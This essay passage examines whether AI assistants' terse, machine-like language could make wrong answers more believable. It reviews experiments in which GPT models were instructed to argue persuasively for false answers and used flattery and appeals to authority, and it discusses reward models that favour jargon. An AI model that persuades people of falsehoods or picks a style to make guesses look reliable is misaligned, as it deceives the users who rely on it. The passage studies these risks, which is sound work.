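Faulty reasoning reduced the effect of the explanations. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the AI's reasons did not logically support its label. An operator who asks the AI for reasons as well as a verdict may gain credibility, but careful readers can then object to those reasons.

For trivia, explanations did not significantly add to the label's effect. These results are less reliable because at least one published example is mislabelled. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classed as deceptive an explanation that correctly said black boxes are bright orange.

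### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Deception would be less dangerous if people soon learned to ignore an assistant that misled them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants chose between two possible answers to each question and rated their confidence before talking to an adviser.

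Each participant discussed five questions. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Adviser | Participants learned the right answers | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
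|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. The researchers estimated how many people would switch by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence. Average confidence was about 21%, so they expected about 40% to switch by chance. In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and far fewer of them followed an adviser that had always been wrong, but 61% still did. They rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their ratings were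 a poor predictor of whether they would rely on it.

In the second experiment, participants did not learn the right answers, and the assistant's record made no difference. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of participants, almost exactly as many as one that had always been right.

In the third experiment, the last question was one that participants had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, and on this question the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose who would learn the right answers, so differences between groups of students could not explain the result. Again, participants became more wary of a bad adviser only when they learned the right answers. Without this feedback, the adviser that had been consistently wrong persuaded 48% of them to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% for the one that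 had been consistently right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some participants in this experiment received only a hint that stated an answer and attributed it to "the LLM Assistant". These hints were the closest of any advice in the experiments to terse, machine-like language. On the last question, they persuaded 17% of participants, compared with 42% for conversations. The hints lacked arguments as well as friendliness, so the gap doesn't show that people distrust terse language. But being brief, impersonal and labelled as AI was not enough to make advice convincing.

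In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Including cases where they already agreed with the adviser, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record helped GPT-5 but made no significant difference for the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers may have explained even correct answers badly. The researchers called both just "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones.

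### Whether true claims had an advantage

If arguments for true answers were much more convincing than arguments for false ones, people could often resist a wrong assistant without outside help. In the first two experiments, true claims had no significant advantage on the last question. In the fourth experiment, where participants were mostly confident, human advisers persuaded 65% when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

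Jones and colleagues combined the experiments and found that the truth's advantage depended on how confident participants were beforehand. In their model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is more like the first group, so a true answer has little advantage over a false one in convincing them.

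Correct answers also seem to have this advantage only when they come with an argument. In the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted the assistant's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. For one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. A hint gives readers no reasoning to check for flaws. Terse answers may therefore convince fewer people but make it harder to tell which answers are wrong.

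In these experiments, the researchers told GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to argue for falsehoods. The results show what can happen when an operator gives a model that instruction, but not how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers and might have been more careful if something had been at stake.

### Choosing a register in order to be believed

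None of these studies tested whether a model uses machine-like language because it expects the listener to believe it. To show this, researchers would have to find that a model changes its style when it learns what a listener trusts, especially when its answer is weak, and that it does so without anyone telling it to persuade.

The closest evidence comes from an analysis of 3,563 conversations in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The models used mathematics and appeals to authority more often when the participant disagreed with them, and flattery more often when the participant agreed. When they argued for a false answer, they more often acknowledged the participant's view before contradicting it.

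However, the researchers had told the models to be as persuasive as possible, so the models may have changed only because they were following instructions. Some changes also have a simpler explanation. The models used mathematics less often for false answers than for true ones, probably because it is hard to produce a correct calculation for a wrong answer. Technical content in these conversations was therefore a sign that the model was right, which is the opposite of exploitation.

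The tactics associated with success were not machine-like either. The odds that a model persuaded someone who disagreed were 1.55 times as high when it used flattery as when it didn't. The odds were 0.56 times as high when it appealed to authority, although this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other tactics. These figures do not show which tactics work, because the models may have appealed to authority when a participant was already resisting. But a model trained on these conversations to be believed would be more likely to become flattering than impersonal.

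Adapting to the listener may do little to make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, giving models information about the participant increased the average change in opinion by only 0.43 points. The models could have used that information to change their arguments as well as their register, so adapting the register alone might have an even smaller effect.

### The step nobody has tested

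The argument that a model could exploit the stereotype rests partly on findings and partly on inference. Experiments have shown that selecting replies for persuasion can lower accuracy, that an operator can get convincing falsehoods from a model, and that people without feedback go on relying on a bad adviser. The claim that a machine-like register would contribute to any of this is an inference, because the register's effect on belief is uncertain even when the content stays the same.

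The claim that training would make a model use this register more for wrong answers is also an inference. Reward models accept jargon more often than people do, so training could leave more of it in a model's answers. But this would be exploitation only if jargon also stopped being associated with correct answers, as terseness did in the earlier example of 100 answers. Researchers could check for this change in a real model by having it answer the same questions before and after training, then counting the terse technical answers among the right and the wrong ones.

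If models did start to use machine-like language more in their wrong answers, researchers would still need to test whether it misleads anyone. They would have to compare how many people accept the same wrong answers in machine-like language and in neutral language.

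## Whether training should break the link

No experiment has shown that a model uses machine-like language to make its mistakes more believable, but developers already decide how their models sound. They offer plain and friendly versions of the same chatbot and publish rules on tone, confidence and manipulation. They could go further and use training to remove any association between register and accuracy, although that can mean several different things.

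### Plain-speaking options in ChatGPT

In April 2025, many users complained that ChatGPT flattered them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that recent updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promised fixes, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (2025). In the meantime, TechRadar recommended "Absolute Mode", a prompt by a Reddit user, MrJaxendale. Users could paste it into ChatGPT to request replies that had no emojis, filler, questions, offers or transitional phrases and ended as soon as they had given the information. TechRadar reported that ChatGPT then answered in as few words as possible.

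The prompt contains no request to check facts or admit uncertainty, and a model that stops right after the requested information may leave out a useful warning. A prompt only gives the model more text to respond to, although phrases such as "disable all latent behaviors" are worded as if they changed a machine's settings. The same model writes both the friendly and the blunt replies, but a user could easily think the blunt ones come from a more objective system underneath.

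OpenAI later added a plain style of its own, first called Robot and then Efficient. CNET's reviewer wrote in *I Tried Out ChatGPT's New Personalities and It Mocked Me* that Robot gave succinct answers in short sentences. On its help page, OpenAI describes Efficient as "concise and plain" and recommends it for technical tasks, checklists and troubleshooting. A separate option, Professional, uses formal language and business jargon. Users can also turn individual traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and emojis up or down, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*.

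OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says these controls let users "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". That claim is about what ChatGPT can do and does not guarantee that every style is equally accurate. Even OpenAI's sample answers differ in substance. When a user asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Efficient answer was "Possible but limited" and the Candid answer was "not really". When a user asked whether they were overthinking an unanswered message, the Professional and Candid answers were that they probably were, but the Efficient answer was that nobody could conclude anything without more data. These are single examples, and a model can also give two different answers in the same style.

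The default style also changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026. OpenAI made them more conversational in January and more measured in February. In March it reduced unnecessary caveats, "overly declarative phrasing" and teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it cut back on long answers and bullet points. OpenAI says the update that reduced caveats also made answers more accurate, so the model may have needed fewer of them. But a user who had learned in January how much a caveat meant would have had to relearn it by the spring.

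### Rules on tone, confidence and manipulation

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), calls for answers that are succinct and direct but also warm and "less mechanical". By default, the model should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend.

OpenAI illustrates these rules with good and bad answers. When a curious user asks how two apps can agree on a secret encryption key, OpenAI marks a short, correct explanation as a violation because of its "dry tone". It also rejects an answer in which numbers "whirl around" in an "intricate mathematical dance". Elsewhere, it faults a correct answer about planetary orbits for "accuracy but detachment". OpenAI therefore steers its models away from machine-like language even when the content is right, although users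 and developers can override these defaults.

The rules on uncertainty are stricter about precision that a model can't justify. When a model is unsure of a number, it should round it and use words such as "about". OpenAI accepts the answer that over 100 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but marks "127 species" as a violation. By the same rule, a model with a rough estimate should write "about 90 °C" rather than "90.0 °C". OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Models should express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them.

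OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. The release notes list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the rules on tone. But the August update clarified how models should handle false premises, where Giskard found that short answers did badly.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses a similar issue under honesty. It says the company's model Claude should be calibrated, which includes not conveying more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also not create false impressions, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature (suggesting something false without stating it). An unnecessary decimal place could break this rule by suggesting a measurement that nobody made.

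Anthropic also rules out persuasion techniques that exploit "psychological weaknesses or biases". A model would break this rule if it chose a technical style because people trust machines, but not if it gave the same answer because an engineer had asked for brevity. Developers would therefore find it hard to check this rule from the answers alone. Companies that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, including a terse, technical one, but they may not have it give users false information that could deceive them.

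### Three ways to break the link

None of these rules is specifically about the association between register and accuracy. A developer who wanted to break it could aim for any of these results:

- **Equal accuracy:** answers in every register are equally likely to be correct.
- **Neutral rewards:** training gives no credit for register when the content is the same.
- **Changed beliefs:** readers stop treating register as a sign of accuracy.

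A developer can make rewards neutral between registers, make all registers equally accurate, or get readers to trust them equally, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. Readers may still trust terse answers more after all registers have become equally accurate. A model trained with neutral rewards may still be terse mostly when it is right, for example because it writes less about easy questions.

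### Equal accuracy in every register

The best reason to aim for equal accuracy is that people who choose a friendly voice should not get more wrong answers. In the Oxford experiment, Qwen-32B was right 73% of the time after warm training and 81% after cold training. Developers can also test for such a gap without knowing anything about readers' beliefs, by asking the same questions in every style and counting the errors.

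Even a model that passes this test can be right more often when it is terse. Suppose it answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right in any register. It uses the terse register mostly for easy questions:

| Questions | Terse answers | Correct | Friendly answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 36 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Hard | 10 | 5 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
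| All | 50 | 41 (82%) | 50 | 29 (58%) |

Of these answers, 82% of the terse ones are correct, compared with only 58% of the friendly ones, but changing an answer's register would not make it more or less likely to be right. Matching tone to task, as Shi and colleagues propose, could produce this pattern if models are better at the subjects that get a direct tone. So could OpenAI's rule that simple factual questions should get shorter answers than complicated ones.

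This is an argument against relying on tone, but not necessarily against matching it to the task. The terse register in the table is a sign that the question was probably easy. Terse answers to hard questions mislead readers, who expect them to be right 82% of the time when the actual rate is only 50%. A developer could remove the pattern by giving half of the easy questions a chatty answer, but that would annoy people who wanted a quick fact. Stating doubt openly when a question is hard would be more useful.

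The main objection to equal accuracy is that a developer can achieve it by making the better register worse. If cold Qwen-32B fell to 73%, the two versions would be equally accurate, but neither would have improved. Training therefore has to raise the accuracy of the weaker register. Very short answers also leave too little room to correct a false premise, so a model would have to be allowed to break its style when a correction takes another sentence.

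Making all answers equally accurate can also make readers' beliefs less correct. In the earlier example of 100 answers, readers expected 71% of terse answers to be right. They would trust those answers too much if all answers became 60% accurate. If the figure were 71%, their only mistake would be trusting the other answers too little.

### No reward for register alone

Suppose a reward model gives a wrong answer 7.2 points when it's written in technical language and 6.8 when it's written in everyday language. Training on these scores pushes the language model towards technical language without making its answers more accurate. With neutral rewards, both versions would get the same score.

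Breaking the link targets the step where training could teach a model to exploit the stereotype, and it works whether or not readers hold the stereotype. Developers also have methods for this, such as counterfactual data augmentation, which brought reward models' overall preference for jargon close to people's.

Neutral rewards require pairs of answers that differ only in manner, but developers usually have a language model write them, and it can change the content too. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of language habits, describes a study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI editing changed what writers meant even when the prompt allowed only grammar corrections. If rewriting an answer in plain words also weakens a claim, equal scores would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference. For instance, "90.0 °C" and "about 90 °C" should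 not always get the same score. Someone has to check that both versions make the same claims.

Strict neutrality would also serve experts poorly. An engineer with a broken pump may want just a part number and a pressure reading, and a reward model that gave no credit for register could not train a language model to answer that way. Developers can avoid this by scoring correctness and suitability separately. A terse answer would then get credit for suitability when the user had asked for brevity, but no extra credit for correctness. The engineer would get the short answer, and training would not reward the model for using the same style to make a guess look better.

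Terse answers can be hard to read, even for people who want them. Wu and colleagues cite a user who found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and more tiring than earlier models' prose. This is one person's impression, reported without the prompts or answers, but it is a reason to measure reading effort separately from length. Wu and colleagues recommend that tests of style instructions also measure accuracy and how much of the relevant content an answer covers. They also warn that a list of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgements.

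Developers' usual tests may miss a problem with style. OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference data did not show that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was overly flattering, and the company had to withdraw the update after releasing it.

Neutral rewards might also leave some of the association in place. Before this training, models learn from text that includes encyclopedias and casual forum posts, which differ in both tone and reliability. A model could learn from this to be more careful with facts when it writes like an encyclopedia. Removing a reward for that style would not necessarily undo this, so a developer would still have to compare accuracy across styles.

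### Changing what readers believe

If readers trust a register too much, the most direct remedy is to correct their belief. People who know that a terse answer can be a guess are better protected with every chatbot, including those whose developers do nothing about the problem. A developer could label each style in the personality menu with how often its answers were right in the developer's tests.

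But simple notices have little effect. In the sunscreen experiment, a warning that ChatAI's data sources were unknown barely affected how objective it seemed. A warning about style would be more abstract than one about data, and users would see it before they had a specific answer to doubt.

Training can also make readers too suspicious of terse answers. Suppose 50 terse answers include 30 right ones and 20 wrong ones, as in the earlier example after the model's change. Readers who learn to reject terse answers avoid the 20 errors but also reject the 30 correct answers. They need other evidence to judge each answer, which a general suspicion of machine-like language does not provide.

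People's beliefs about machines also come from calculators, search engines and other companies' chatbots, so no single developer can undo a stereotype about all of them. That is a weak argument against neutral rewards, because a developer can still stop its own model from benefiting from the stereotype, even if it persists.

A company might still worry about losing users to a competitor whose model sounds more authoritative. This risk seems small judging by votes on Arena, where users mostly favoured long and cheerful answers, which a machine-like register does not produce. If such a register did win users, companies that voluntarily avoided it would be at a greater disadvantage, and developers would have a stronger reason to agree on a common test.

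A model that tries to change its users' beliefs may also be manipulating them. Anthropic allows Claude to influence people by sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. Under that standard, Claude could tell users that a style makes no difference to accuracy, if that is true, but it could not deliberately make wrong answers sound mechanical to teach users to distrust the style.

### Terseness as a signal of confidence

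Instead of breaking the link, a developer could strengthen it. The model would use the terse register only when it was confident, and readers who believed terse answers more would then be right to. Suppose again that a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, but that 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones are terse:

| | Terse | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong | 4 | 36 |
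| Chance of being correct | 93% | 14% |

A reader who accepts the terse answers and checks the rest now checks 42 answers and lets 4 errors through, compared with 58 checks and 12 errors in the original example. The reader gets this improvement without changing habits. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, which supports part of this idea.

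Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes using terseness in this way. The nearest research is on linguistic calibration, which means making a model's expressions of confidence match how often it is right. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's finished answer so that the wording conveys to readers an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

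Readers interpret the same phrase differently, so the method represents its meaning as a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. The curve's mean is the average confidence that readers perceive, and its concentration shows how much they agree. Suppose two phrases both suggest an 80% chance on average. If the first has a concentration of 100, 95% of readers would take it to mean between about 72% and 87%. If the second has a concentration of 10, the range would be about 52% to 97%, so the first phrase is the better signal.

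The method improved calibration across several models and sets of questions, and did better than prompting a model to express its confidence well. But it changes words whose meaning readers roughly share. Readers might vary widely in how much confidence they infer from a short answer, since whether participants at Harvard found short answers machine-like depended on the question.

### Keeping the signal honest

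A signal that readers believe is worth faking. If a model earns approval for sounding confident, it has a reason to be terse when it is wrong, so training has to make that costly. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes gives an order but not the size of each step, and the size matters. Suppose a developer gave 4 points for a confident right answer, 3 for a hedged right answer, 2 for no answer, 1 for a hedged wrong answer and 0 for a confident wrong answer. The model's average score would depend on how likely it was to be right:

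| Chance of being right | No answer | Hedged answer | Confident answer | Confident answer, if a confident error costs 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

With equal steps between scores, the model does best by sounding confident when it has more than a 50% chance of being right and by not answering when the chance is lower, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident error loses 6 points instead of earning 0, sounding confident is best only above 87.5%, and hedging is best between 50% and 87.5%. A developer who wanted terse answers to signal confidence could use the same scores, with "terse" in place of "confident".

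The scores work only if the developer knows which answers are right. This is possible for arithmetic or exam questions but much harder for open-ended advice, so the model would have to apply the habit it learned on questions with known answers to questions without them. If people judge the answers instead, they will reward any errors they miss.

The model also needs a sound estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Studies find that such statements tend to be overconfident and become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Developers can correct a model's internal probabilities from outside. In temperature scaling, for example, they use questions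 with known answers to find a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. But the correction may not work for other questions.

Suppose the model is asked about a harder subject, where only 30 of 100 answers are correct, and still uses the terse register for 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. It then gives 27 correct terse answers and 7 wrong ones, so a terse answer is right 79% of the time instead of 93%, even though the register separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Readers who had learned to expect 93% would not notice the drop unless they checked the answers.

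A confidence signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as match the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to accept.

The strongest objection to using terseness to signal how sure the model is is that people also want terseness for other reasons. Anyone who selects Efficient gets terse answers whether the model is sure or not, and so do all the customers of a company that asks for a brisk persona. Users and companies would have to give up control of style for the signal to keep its meaning. The model can avoid this conflict by stating its confidence in words. "Boiling point at 3,000 m: about 90 °C (fairly sure)" is terse, and a friendly answer could include the same remark. A model can follow Anthropic's rule on calibration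 and OpenAI's on expressing doubt in any style.

### Leaving style to users

The other alternative is to let people choose how a chatbot sounds and give them better ways to find out whether it is right. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of maximising users' freedom to customise the assistant. Another advantage is that once a user chooses a terse style, all the answers are terse, so the style cannot make one answer from that chatbot seem more reliable than another. The user also knows that the style is a setting.

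Sources can give readers information that style does not. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI accepts an answer in which the model looks up the figure and gives 6,972,807 for January 2025, naming the website Worldometer and its use of United Nations data. It marks as a violation an answer that gives 6,109,644, the 2022 census figure, as the current population, because that number is probably out of date. Both figures are exact to the last person, so readers could not use precision to choose between them, but dates and sources would let them check.

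The main weakness is that many people do not check. In the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, almost a third of participants never visited an ordinary website. Citations can also become a surface feature. A reader who sees a link may believe the claim without opening the page, which may not support what the model wrote.

People also do not always choose what helps them judge well. In three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in 2026, Wu and colleagues found that advice validating people's behaviour made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Yet people trusted the validating assistants more. The experiments tested flattery in personal disputes, not register in factual answers, but they are a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as proof that a style is harmless.

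Jones and colleagues found that feedback makes people warier of a bad adviser, but a small change in reliability is hard for one person to notice. If a model's terse answers went from 71% correct to 60%, a user would have to check about 140 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard. At one answer a day, this would take more than four months, and the developer might change the model's manner again in that time.

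A developer could run the same comparison on thousands of questions after every update and publish the results for each personality. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and date of any model under test. They cite the Chinese company Xiaomi, which replaced a model with a new version under the same name in September 2026. Without such records, users could not tell whether published accuracy figures still applied to the chatbot they were using.

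### Making every answer plain

A developer could also reduce human-like tone in every answer, as Cheng and colleagues did with DumT. This would remove the contrast between plain and friendly answers within one chatbot. But if people do believe plain answers more, it would also lead them to believe more wrong answers. In the original example, 12 of the model's 40 wrong answers were terse. If all its answers became terse, a reader who accepted every terse answer would accept all 40 errors.

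This objection assumes that readers would keep trusting a style after it became universal. They might instead stop noticing it, as people seem to have stopped treating desktop computers socially. The objection also assumes that plainness increases belief. But people adopted wrong answers more often from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one, so a plainer tone could just as well reduce reliance. The objection is a good reason to test such a change before making it, but it isn't evidence that the change would do harm.

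A more practical problem is that people often express doubt in the first person, with phrases like "I think" and "I'm not sure", which OpenAI recommends. A model that learns to avoid "I" may drop these phrases along with the pleasantries and state its guesses as facts. A developer who trains a model to sound less human would have to make sure it still expresses its doubts in impersonal words, such as "this estimate is uncertain".
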